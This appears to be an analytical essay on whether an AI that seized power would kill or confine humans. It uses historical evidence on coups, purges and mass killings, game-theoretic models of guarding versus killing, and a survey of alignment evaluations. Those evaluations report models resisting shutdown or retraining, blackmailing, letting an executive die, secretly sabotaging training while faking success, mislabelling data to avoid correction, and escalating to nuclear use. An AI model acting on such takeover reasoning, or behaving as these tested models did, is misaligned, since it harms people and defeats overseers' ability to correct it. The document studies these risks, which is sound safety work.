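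An AI that already ran one government's weapons and communications would resemble the insiders who carry out coups, but to every other government it would look more like a foreign invader. A coup also has to succeed in only one capital, while a world takeover would have to succeed in nearly two hundred countries or frighten most of them into giving up.

De Bruin's explanation of why some coups are bloodier than others is more useful for thinking about AI than the overall rate. Coups against military rulers are less violent than coups against civilian dictators. She argues that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed, and they are more concerned about the damage that suppressing it by force would do. They also tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to keep it. Coups led by senior officers cause less bloodshed than those led by junior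 officers or enlisted soldiers.

So a coup may be bloodless largely because the losers see that they have lost and expect to live. A kind AI could lead people to expect to live by offering them good lives under its rule, if they believed the offer. Convincing them that they have lost is harder, because people have no experience of judging an AI's strength. An AI that openly controlled several armies might persuade them to surrender, as a general can, but one with hidden advantages might have to demonstrate them, and the demonstration could kill people.

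### Whether an AI needs subjects

Several readers of Greenblatt's notes objected that the comparison with coups is misleading because coup leaders want a population to rule. Killing taxpayers and miners would make power less rewarding for them, but an AI with robots might need neither. Greenblatt answered that rulers of countries whose wealth is mostly mineral need very few of their citizens. He accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps human plotters, but still thought the lesson of bloodless coups applied to AI.

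His mineral example may count against him, because the rulers who need their people least may be the most likely to kill them. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when parties to a conflict choose mass killing and tests the model on data about countries and ethnic groups. The model predicts that mass killings are most likely where natural resources are very profitable, labour is unproductive, society is polarised and institutions limit how the profits can be shared. The data confirmed the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds.

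In a simplified example, if a person's work is worth 10 to the ruler and the person's share of the oil money costs 4, the ruler gains 6 by keeping the person alive. If the work is worth only 1, the ruler loses 3 by keeping the person alive. Human work might be worth almost nothing to an AI with good robots.

How much an AI would gain by killing people also depends on how much they can demand. If they ask only for food and shelter, keeping them alive also takes almost none of the AI's resources. But while they can still fight, they may be able to demand half of the world's resources, as in Goldstein's bargaining model. An AI that doesn't care about people could then gain a great deal from their deaths, especially if neither side trusted the other to keep to an agreed division.

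Unlike the oil-rich ruler, a kind AI values people whether or not they work. Robots would remove one of its reasons to spare them, but not the main one. The objection that an AI would not need subjects is therefore stronger when the AI is indifferent to people. But even an indifferent AI might need some people while its power is contested. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a time.

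### When dictators remove their rivals

The greatest danger to a new dictator often comes from colleagues who command soldiers, and removing them can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In 1999 the Pakistani prime minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters in the army took over within 17 hours.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks when a dictator can purge officers without provoking a coup. In her model, officers have a chance *p*₁ of overthrowing the dictator now and would have a chance *p*₂ later if he left them alone. He can choose a purge of strength *c*, which takes time to work and reduces their later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers accept the purge as long as their later chance is at least as good as their present one, so the strongest purge they will accept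 is *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

If the officers' chance of success is 10 percent now and would be 40 percent later, the dictator can choose a purge of strength 3, which cuts their later chance to 10 percent. If their chance is 40 percent now and would be 10 percent later, they attack at once, whatever he does. The model therefore predicts that dictators purge their rivals when the threat is temporarily low, contrary to the usual view.

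Sudduth studied 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 and found purges in 320 of 3,200 years of rule. Dictators who had come to power in a coup were less likely than others to lose it in another coup during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge the military during roughly their first six. A successful coup shows that the new ruler has strong support, so potential plotters hold back for a while. Leaders also removed higher-ranking officers when the risk of a coup was low by their country's standards.

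An AI might have a similar opportunity after it had won a battle but before people had recovered. If it had disabled most armies and expected them to be working again within a year, that year might be the most dangerous time for the engineers. The AI would have a reason to act before people regained their strength, and until then they could do little to stop it.

The rest of the model fits less well. Officers tolerate a purge because they expect to be stronger later, but people facing a rapidly improving AI would expect to be weaker, so by the model's logic they would attack at once. A killing also takes effect immediately, while officers dismissed in Sudduth's purges keep influence over their former soldiers for some time.

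Most of the purges were dismissals or demotions, and Sudduth writes that killing large numbers of the elite is very rare. Leaders who do it usually control the secret police completely and have already removed many rivals. Imprisoning a rival can also be safer for the ruler than killing him. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* describes the Saudi prince bin Nayef, who was arrested in March 2020 and charged with treason. His arrest cleared the way for Mohammed bin Salman to succeed his father without provoking relatives to retaliate, as an execution might have.

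An AI could dismiss people in a similar way by cancelling their passwords and taking them off the army's payroll. That would work on a general whose power depends on his post, but less well on an engineer whose power comes from what she knows.

### When governments kill civilians

Governments that rarely kill their own generals have killed very large numbers of civilians in wars. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often depend on local people for supplies, so governments attack those people instead. Mass killing was much more likely when guerrillas had strong local support or posed a major military threat.

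Two other studies connect mass killing with contested power. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) examined 126 internal wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them, or 28 percent. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* found that involvement in a civil war was the most consistent predictor of such killing, and a better one than the concentration of power. Harff's 28 percent can't serve as an estimate for AI, because every case in her study was a human state already in crisis, and the governments often hated their victims as well as fearing them.

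Killing civilians might be less common if it never worked. Downes notes in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* that some governments have defeated insurgencies with indiscriminate violence, although many experts expect it to turn people against a government. His case study is the British campaign against the Boers in South Africa from 1899 to 1902. British troops burned farms and moved civilians into camps, which were meant to cut off the guerrillas' supplies. The camps were a way to restrain civilians, but tens of thousands of people died in them, mostly of disease, because the army failed to provide enough food and medical care.

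A kind AI would try to avoid such deaths, but while its power was contested it might not have enough doctors or clean water for millions of prisoners. It might need to take far fewer prisoners than the British did if it could use cameras and phone records to identify the people helping its enemies. This would work less well if people destroyed the cameras or if supporters of the resistance looked much like everyone else in the data.

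The evidence on wars seems to conflict with Sudduth's, since governments kill civilians when the threat is high but dictators purge officers when it is low. One explanation is that officers can strike back within hours, while villagers who feed guerrillas usually can't. If an AI followed the same pattern, it might hesitate to attack generals who could launch missiles and instead kill unarmed people who mattered to the resistance. The engineers would be among those unarmed people until their own AI was ready.

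### Stalin's terror as a disputed case

In 1937 and 1938, the Soviet authorities sentenced about 680,000 people to death, according to their own records. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's prime minister at the time, later defended the terror as a way to ensure that the country had no fifth column, or hidden group of enemies at home, when war came. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk also considers fear of a fifth column an important motive. On this account, Stalin killed people for what they might do years later, much as an AI might kill anyone who could one day build a rival.

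Historians disagree about how far this explains the terror. J. Arch Getty puts more weight on regional party leaders, who feared local enemies and pressed for harsher measures. Others emphasise Stalin's wish to remove anyone who might limit his personal power. Molotov also had an obvious reason to present the killings as national defence, since he had signed many of the execution lists.

Stalin's position at home was already very strong, which fits Sudduth's view that a leader must control the police before he can kill on a large scale. He was much less secure abroad, with Germany and Japan both hostile. An AI could be in a similar position if it had full control of one continent and feared an attack from another. It might then kill people on its own continent who were no danger by themselves, in case they helped an invader.

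The killings probably did not make the Soviet Union safer. They deprived the army of many experienced commanders shortly before the German invasion, and several hundred thousand Soviet citizens still served with German forces. Nobody can know how many would have done so without the terror.

The 680,000 deaths were about 0.4 percent of the Soviet population, and the same share of today's world population would be more than 30 million people. The largest operation began with an order of July 1937 that set an initial quota of about 76,000 executions. Local officials asked for higher quotas, partly to prove their loyalty, and Moscow granted them, until the operation had killed about 387,000 people. Instead of local officials, an AI might use thousands of copies of itself to search for hidden chips. If it judged those copies by how many suspects they found, its list of people to kill could grow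 in much the same way.

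## Whether overwhelming power makes killing unnecessary

Stalin could fear a fifth column because he had enemies abroad whom it could help. An AI that had won everywhere would have no such enemies. People couldn't defeat it themselves, but they might still be able to build something that could.

### The threat of a second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that humanity alone might have no chance against a superintelligence, but worries that people might build a second one that could match it. The first AI could protect all its factories and computers against anything people came up with, or watch everyone so closely that no project got far. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart for their materials before they could build a rival.

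He offers this as an extra reason for an indifferent AI to kill, and thinks the AI's demand for energy and materials would be reason enough. He also says that people are "in the clear" if an AI enjoys having them around more than anything it could build from their parts. That conclusion seems premature, because he doesn't compare the AI's fondness for people with the threat from a rival.

One reader of the post objected that a superintelligence would be much better than humanity at building new superintelligences. If so, its own creations may be a greater danger to it than anything people make. An AI that sends copies of itself to thousands of stars needs some defence against copies that go wrong, and perhaps against aliens. Much of that defence would also work against a rival built by people. The AI would therefore need most of its secure infrastructure even if it killed everyone, so killing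 them would save only the resources needed for the rest.

### A guard for every person

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* proposed several superintelligent guards for every human, and thought they would use little energy. The AI wouldn't have to invent anything, because the guards would be more of the same robots and software it used everywhere else. They could also help run the place where people lived, which the commenter likened to a retirement home.

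Rough arithmetic supports the claim about energy, even on less generous assumptions. Suppose each person has five guards, and each guard uses a kilowatt, about ten times what a human body uses. The guards for 8 billion people would then use 40 terawatts. That is about twice as much as humanity uses today, and an AI that still relied on the Earth's power stations couldn't spare it. But the Sun gives off nearly ten trillion times as much power as the guards would use, so an AI that had enclosed the Sun would need only a tiny fraction of its energy for them.

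Leaving the Earth its daylight would mean giving up about half a billionth of the Sun's output, more than 4,000 times the energy the guards would use. The AI could recover most of that energy by moving people into artificially lit habitats, though a kind AI might think that people would hate it.

The reply is therefore convincing about resources, at least once the AI has expanded beyond the Earth. It is less convincing about safety, because the commenter assumed that the guards could not be overcome.

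### Keeping watch for billions of years

In another online discussion, a sceptic argued that humans might build a second AI that escaped and threatened the first. One reply was that a very powerful AI could make people harmless about as easily as it could vaporise the Earth. The sceptic doubted this, because killing everyone would probably take less than a day, while stopping people from ever building computers might require a world government or a separate AI to oversee the Earth. The sceptic thought it would be harder still to do this while leaving people free to run their own societies.

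The next reply was that the AI could let people have computers if its own were vastly better. The sceptic agreed that an army of a billion soldiers would barely notice an army of a hundred, but was less sure that an AI with a trillion times as much computing power could ignore a small rival. The doubt seems reasonable, because a hundred soldiers can't beat a billion by being clever, but a small AI might find one flaw in software that the large AI runs on all its machines.

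The discussion then turned to using many small superintelligent police drones, which could watch each person continuously and block any physical action, while the AI built controls into every computer and robot. People could live in great wealth, and the drones would intervene only if someone tried something like triggering vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached.

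The sceptic wasn't sure that drones could contain people for 10³⁶ years, a rough estimate of how long life might last in the universe. In that time, somebody as gifted as the mathematician Ramanujan might work out in their head how to program an AI, explain it to others and run it somewhere the drones weren't tracking. People might also have far more intelligent children. If the AI kept people alive only as long as the Sun lasts, the drones would need to contain them for about five billion years.

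Suppose the AI will accept a total risk of one in a billion over those five billion years. If the risk is the same every year, it must stay below about 2 in 10¹⁹ a year. At that rate, a system would fail on average once in about 360 million times the present age of the universe. For the same total risk over 10³⁶ years, the limit would be 1 in 10⁴⁵ a year.

Five guards per person could meet the limit for five billion years if they failed independently. Divided among 8 billion people, the limit is about 2.5 in 10²⁹ per person per year. If each guard had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all five of a person's guards would fail that year would be 1 in 10³⁰, which is below the limit.

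But guards that run the same software would probably share the same weaknesses. If there were a one-in-a-trillion chance each year that someone would find a trick that worked on all of them, the risk over five billion years would be 0.5 percent, or five million times the limit. Adding more identical guards wouldn't reduce that risk. Guards with different designs would help, but the AI would then have to create and trust many minds unlike its own, which is close to the danger it wanted to avoid.

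### Why the limit may be less strict

The yearly limit is so low partly because the calculation assumes that the risk never falls. An AI with overwhelming power would probably keep learning and building, while its prisoners would have only what it allowed them. If the yearly risk halved every century, the total would stay below about 144 times the first year's risk, however long the AI guarded them. The AI could then start with a yearly risk of 7 in a trillion, 35 million times the limit for a constant risk, and still keep the total below one in a billion.

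This works only if the risk keeps falling. If it levelled off at 1 in 10²⁰ a year, five billion years would add 5 in 100 billion to the total, but over 10³⁶ years failure would be practically certain. An AI that expected its lead to shrink would also have a reason to kill sooner, just as human rulers often purge rivals after a victory because they expect the threat to return.

The AI can also guard people for a century and then decide again. Suppose guarding them carries a risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and the AI doesn't expect that to fall. Over the life of the Sun, the risk adds up to five in a million. An AI with a care weight of one billionth would kill everyone now if it had to choose once and for all. But guarding people for another century adds a risk of only one in ten trillion. If the AI has more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding a much safer form of restraint in that century,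 it does better to wait.

The AI could make the same choice again every century. But if thousands of centuries passed without any progress, it might conclude that no safer method existed. Waiting would then lose its value, and killing might again look like the better choice.

The AI wouldn't necessarily lose everything if people escaped. If a group escaped once every thousand years, and one escape in a million led to a rival superintelligence, there would be five million escapes and about five rivals in five billion years. If each rival took over one star system before the AI destroyed it, an AI with ten trillion stars would lose about five of them, or one in two trillion. Distance would also limit the losses, because a rival that starts on Earth might need thousands of years to reach the AI's other settlements.

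Distance would not protect the AI from a flaw in its software, though. A rival could send a message at the speed of light and take over every copy of the AI that read it. If such an attack were possible, the AI would be almost as vulnerable with ten trillion stars as with one. It could protect itself by cutting its settlements off from any signal sent from near the Earth, but that would make it hard for the settlements to work together.

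An AI might also be able to stop guarding people long before the Sun dies. If it cared only about people now alive, it could let them live out their natural lives and prevent any more births. It would then need to guard them for perhaps 120 years, and a yearly risk of 8 in a trillion would keep the total risk below one in a billion. Most people would probably consider this a terrible end for humanity, even though nobody was killed. But if the AI cured ageing, as a kind AI might well want to, the same people could live for billions of years and it would have to keep guarding them.

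Assuming there is only one AI can make it look more secure than it is, because several AIs might have overwhelming power over humans but not over one another. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* compared this with the colonial powers, which conquered other peoples while constantly fighting each other. One AI might arm another's human prisoners, as European empires sometimes armed each other's enemies. People would then be dangerous to an AI because its rivals might help them, and the war between the AIs would matter more than anything people could do alone.

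### Two different ideas of survival

The sceptic in the drone discussion thought that keeping people alive only until the Sun died was "essentially the same as extinction in terms of value-lost". Five billion years is almost nothing compared with 10³⁶ years. Soares doesn't claim to know whether people would end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid, and he similarly says it doesn't matter much compared with securing the rest of the universe for a wonderful future.

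Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that it would be misleading to tell people they will almost certainly die if the speaker actually expects humanity to keep a small share of the universe. Similarly, the commenter said, climate activists shouldn't claim that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone, even if the exaggeration helps their cause. Soares replied that he did expect literal deaths, and thought it unlikely that humanity would simply be confined to the solar system.

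The commenter's standard is the relevant one for the engineers' case. If an AI takes all the other stars and guards everyone on Earth for five billion years, that may be a disaster for humanity's prospects, but the AI still hasn't killed the engineers.

### Christiano's figures

Christiano estimated that sparing people would take much less than a trillionth of a moderately advanced civilisation's resources and leave much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He points out that people would spend more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

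A trillionth of the Sun's output would give each person nearly 50 kilowatts, about 20 times what the average person uses today. It would also easily supply enough energy for the five guards.

The figure for risk is more of a problem. Suppose an AI has proportional care and a care weight of one trillionth. If being "seriously inconvenienced" meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be a thousand times worse for the AI than everyone's death, so the AI would kill. It would spare people only if "much less than" one in a billion meant less than one in a trillion.

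But suppose an inconvenience means a revolt in which the AI loses a ten-thousandth of its resources. A one-in-a-billion chance of that is an expected loss of one ten-trillionth of its resources, a tenth of the one-trillionth care weight. The AI then spares people if the guards use less than the other nine tenths. On Christiano's scale, a ten-thousandth of humanity's resources is about $10 billion a year, similar to the damage from a bad hurricane. If guards used no resources, the same care weight would be enough as long as the AI lost less than a thousandth of its resources in an average revolt.

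So Christiano's conclusion depends on how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. A riot or a stolen spaceship would inconvenience the AI, while a rival superintelligence might destroy it. His estimate would be more useful if it gave a separate probability for each kind of failure.

It is also hard for anyone to be sure that a risk is as low as one in a billion. An AI might think there was a one-in-a-million chance that it had misunderstood something basic about people or physics, and a 10 percent chance that it would lose control if it had. That alone gives a risk of one in ten million. Better guards wouldn't remove this risk, because the AI wouldn't know what it had overlooked.

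Ignorance can also be a reason not to kill. People might turn out to be useful to science or trade, or other powerful beings might react badly to their deaths. If the AI saw a one-in-a-million chance that it would lose a tenth of what it had by killing everyone, for reasons it didn't yet understand, that risk would cancel out the unknown risk of leaving people alive. Even slight care for people could then be enough for the AI to spare them.

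### Why power makes both options cheaper

The sceptic in the drone discussion later conceded that a small AI was unlikely to threaten the existence of a vastly larger one. But the sceptic added that the argument for killing only requires that the threat would set the larger AI back notably more than the killing would, even if both setbacks were tiny.

This is correct for an AI that doesn't care about people. If guarding everyone takes a quadrillionth of its resources and killing everyone takes a quintillionth, guarding takes a thousand times as much, so it kills. A kind AI has to compare its care weight with the difference between the two amounts, not their ratio. If the care weight is one trillionth, everyone's death is about a thousand times worse for it than using the resources to guard them.

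More power would not by itself save people from the indifferent AI. Robots that could guard every person could also kill every person quickly, so each advance is likely to make both options easier and safer for the AI. In the simple model's inequality, the gain from killing shrinks as power grows, but it can stay above zero no matter how powerful the AI becomes. An AI with a care weight of zero would have enough reason to kill for even a tiny gain.

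Human behaviour towards dangerous species shows a similar pattern. Greater power made it easier for people to show mercy to both wolves and smallpox, but they showed it only to wolves, which they cared about. Wolves were once a serious threat to farmers' animals, and by the 1920s Americans had killed off the packs in Yellowstone National Park. In 1995, when the country was richer and more secure, it brought wolves back, although they still kill some livestock. People also became powerful enough to wipe out smallpox in nature, and they did, because hardly anyone valued the virus for its own sake.

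The comparison is imperfect because people might build a more capable rival to the AI, whereas wolves can't build one to us. It also ignores that an AI's stakes can grow. Suppose an AI values all living people as much as one star. Once it expects to control ten trillion stars, those people are worth one ten-trillionth of what it could lose, and sparing them makes sense only if the risk they pose is smaller than that. If its stakes grew a millionfold and the risk fell only a thousandfold, an AI that spared people at first might have a reason to kill them later.

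### How sparing people could still mean confining them

Guarding people can mean anything from locking them in prison cells to letting them live almost normally while drones watch them. The second option would probably be riskier for the AI, since people could travel, meet and use computers. A kind AI would regard imprisonment as a harm, though a smaller one than death.

Suppose drones leave a risk of one in ten billion over the whole period and prisons leave a risk of one in 100 trillion. Suppose also that the AI counts imprisoning everyone as a tenth as bad as killing them, that killing removes the risk entirely, and that all three options take the same resources. The table shows the AI's best choice for three care weights.

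| Care weight for everyone | Loss from killing | Loss from prisons | Loss from drones | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁰ | Kill |
| 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10¹² | About 1 in 10¹³ | 1 in 10¹⁰ | Imprison |
| 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10⁶ | About 1 in 10⁷ | 1 in 10¹⁰ | Guard with drones |

On these figures, a care weight of just over one in 100 trillion is enough for the AI to keep everyone alive, but it needs a weight of about one in a billion to let them out of prison. Arguments that a powerful AI could spare humanity at little loss to itself therefore don't show that it would leave people free. An AI could also become more generous as its position improved. If better drones cut the risk people pose to one in ten trillion, an AI with a care weight of one in a trillion would do slightly better by letting everyone out.

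The engineers would be among the last to benefit from the AI's overwhelming power. Suppose half of the risk that remains under the drones comes from the 5,000 people who know how to build a rival AI. Each of them then adds a risk of one in 100 trillion. If the AI gives all human lives together a weight of one millionth, and each death counts the same, one life weighs about 1.25 in 10¹⁶. The risk from each engineer is about 80 times that weight, so the AI would rather kill the engineer than rely on drones alone.

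Prison would save the engineer's life. If it cut the risk by a factor of 10,000, as in the table, the remaining risk and the harm of imprisonment together would be about a ninth as bad for the AI as the engineer's death. Nearly everyone else would live under drones while the engineers stayed in prison, perhaps until their knowledge was too common or outdated to set them apart. Overwhelming power makes this possible because it lets the AI build a prison that almost never fails, which it probably couldn't do in the contested stage.

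### Mercy because someone may be watching

Even an AI that doesn't care about people might spare them for somebody else's sake. In Christiano's example, people in some possible futures keep control of AI and become very powerful. They could then run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has beaten humanity, and reward it if it behaves kindly. An AI that had really won could not be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

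If the AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was being tested, and the reward for sparing people was worth a thousandth of everything it hoped for, sparing them would have an expected value of a billionth of that total. That is ten times the risk left by the drones, so the AI would spare people even if it didn't care about them at all. For a kind AI, the reward would add to the care weight. Christiano thinks people would happily give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

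Aliens might also offer the AI something in return for keeping humans alive, and much of Greenblatt's optimism comes from this possibility. A commenter asked why aliens should be more likely than the AI to want people kept in a zoo, then suggested that there may be a great many alien civilisations, so a few might care about humans even if most don't.

A more speculative argument, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't depend on contact between agents. On this view, many agents in a big enough universe reason in similar ways, so an AI that decides to respect others' values gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere will respect its own. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about whatever matters greatly to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the idea had looked like "mumbojumbo"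 whenever he examined it closely.

Soares has several objections to relying on observers. Someone would have to reward the AI with something it wants for sparing humans, and he doubts that enough simulators would care about humans in particular. Others might reward it for building giant gold obelisks instead. The AI can't please all of them, and the little that each one offers may be worth less than the resources it would have to give up. The one-in-a-million chance in the example should therefore be the chance of a test that rewards mercy towards humans, minus the chance of one that rewards the opposite.

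Soares finds it more plausible that an AI would sell copies of people to aliens. But it could do that without keeping anyone alive, by scanning everyone's brain, killing them and storing the scans until a buyer appeared. The aliens might then give the copies a pleasant place to live. Soares regards this as a rescue by compassionate aliens after humanity has already lost. It wouldn't help engineers who don't think being stored as a copy is the same as staying alive.

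Observers might matter after a victory mainly because sparing people would then require so little of the AI. If guarding them takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, even a small chance of reward can make it worthwhile. During a war, killing people might improve the AI's chances of winning by 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times the expected reward in the simulation example. A sensible observer might offer a larger reward in that situation, or might test only AIs whose victory was already certain, as in Christiano's example.

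An AI might also fail to think about distant observers until it was too late. A commenter who took these arguments seriously gave this as one reason for doubting them. The commenter still put the chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than half of humanity at roughly 40 percent. The commenter also thought it plausible that the universe would eventually look much the same whether humans or AIs controlled it, but warned that people alive today should perhaps be very worried about what happens "before the dust settles".

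## How today's AI models treat people who threaten to stop them

No AI has yet held the kind of power assumed in these arguments, so nobody has seen one decide what to do about people like the engineers. But researchers can put current models in fictional situations where someone is about to shut down or replace them. The closest test so far is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025.

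### The executive in the server room

The study tested models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, as agents in fictional scenarios. In the main scenario, which the programmer Simon Willison summarises on his blog, the model found out that it would soon be shut down and replaced by a system less aligned with its values. It also found evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Some versions gave the model an explicit goal, such as serving American interests.

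A more extreme scenario tested whether a model would let someone die. The executive in charge of shutting it down was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automated system had sent an emergency alert. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is not an estimate of what current systems would do.

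The scenario resembles the choice about the engineers because the executive is a resister whose death made the model's position safer. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would kill someone it could restrain instead. Blackmail is a form of restraint, and models often used it when they had the chance. In the server room, the executive's life was already in danger, and the model didn't have to choose killing over a milder measure that would have worked just as well.

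Willison calls the scenario particularly contrived. The only person who wants to shut the model down is also the one who is trapped, and the model can affect the rescue. Language models learn partly from fiction, where a computer that could let such a person die usually does. Some of the models may therefore have been continuing a familiar story rather than protecting anything they valued.

### How far the behaviour has fallen

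Blackmail in these tests has become less common, at least among Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, and the rate has been zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic mainly blames gaps in its earlier training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, which didn't prepare them well for work as agents with access to tools. When researchers trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. After they rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values, it fell to 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

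That last result is the most encouraging, because the examples looked so little like the tests. A model that has learned only not to blackmail executives might still sabotage a power station. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had something like this problem. After training on artificial test scenarios, it hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training.

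The fall is harder to interpret because models have also become better at spotting tests. Haiku 4.5 was the first Claude model with a perfect blackmail score. Its system card, Anthropic's safety report for the model, covered an expanded set of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it was withholding the full results because the model had often remarked that it was in a test. The company expected that the model had also recognised many other tests without saying so, and didn't trust the results to show what it would do in a real emergency. There is no similarly clear record of improvement for the lethal scenario as there is for blackmail.

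Later assessments are favourable but general. In June 2026 Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 as low, and a month later its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. When Mythos 5.2 followed in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from misalignment was still low. He had been more sceptical in *Claude Opus 5*, suspecting that the model's excellent results mainly showed that it was the best test taker. An overall rating also combines many kinds of behaviour, so a good one may not show how a model would treat a person who threatened to stop it.

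OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that finding no failures in the company's own tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Resistance without violence

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up the original study with 14 newer models. They looked for new kinds of failure and in several cases found models working against people by milder means than blackmail or murder.

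In one scenario, an AI company planned to train a model in a way that the agent running the experiment believed would stop the model from withdrawing consent. The agent had objected, but the project leader had overruled it and restricted where it could post. As the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that if it openly cancelled the job, the team would restart it, so it secretly made the training appear to succeed while changing nothing. The other 11 models hid an intervention in only one of their 220 runs, though several often blocked or altered the work and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

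Gemini 3.1 Pro also used sabotage in a scenario where the agent itself faced shutdown. These scenarios gave models little to gain from violence, so they can't show what a model would have done if sabotage had failed.

Another of their experiments provides better evidence of a motive. Models had to label transcripts in which a different AI had refused an order, such as one to help with political surveillance. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the instructions said that this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label about 86 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the correct label would no longer discourage refusals, it did so about 17 percent of the time.

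The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the stated consequence must explain most of the difference. The model apparently gave its developer false information to stop people from training away values it approved of. A kind AI that feared retraining would have a similar motive, with much more at stake. But the model mostly stopped lying when the researchers added an easy, formal way to decline, with wrong labels falling to about 4 percent. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, although the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models are especially inclined to defend.

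Lynch and colleagues recount a case from outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Experiments on military crises give models far more destructive options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

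By Payne's count, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. (The first figure may include a few games that had only threats, because his scale ranks a threat against cities above a limited nuclear strike and counts everything from a limited strike upwards as use.) Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

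Some of the models reasoned about striking first. In a scenario about fear of a surprise attack, Gemini argued that it was running out of time to act pre-emptively and launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. Claude was more careful. It doubted the intelligence reports and noted that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, which is the security dilemma. In the games about a rising power and a declining one, Payne always found arguments in the models' reasoning for acting before the balance of power shifted.

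However, the instructions supplied much of this reasoning. In the surprise-attack scenario, they said that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. The rules also rewarded aggression, because territory decided who won. The more extreme action usually gained territory, and a concession would normally have lost it. The games show that models understand the argument for striking first, but a model that cared about people got no credit for sparing them, because the score didn't count deaths.

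The models were also playing characters, such as a leader whose profile described him as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles when they swapped sides, so the profiles can't explain everything.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Even with a deadline, it tried to confine its strikes to military targets. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition. If so, such a model might be most dangerous when it believes it is about to lose for good.

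In a larger study, models recommended nuclear weapons much less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, which had to recommend an action in each of 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

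Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting games instead of answers. In Payne's tournament, the two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would have included it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines, the scoring, and having an opponent to beat.

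Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times, changing the order of the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. Asking just once would often have made a chance result look like a settled preference.

### Survival against human welfare

Other experiments make a model choose more directly between its own survival and the safety of others. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 models that are now old. Four copies of a model had to keep their power from running out for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. They were told that tapping the grid was forbidden and directly harmed people.

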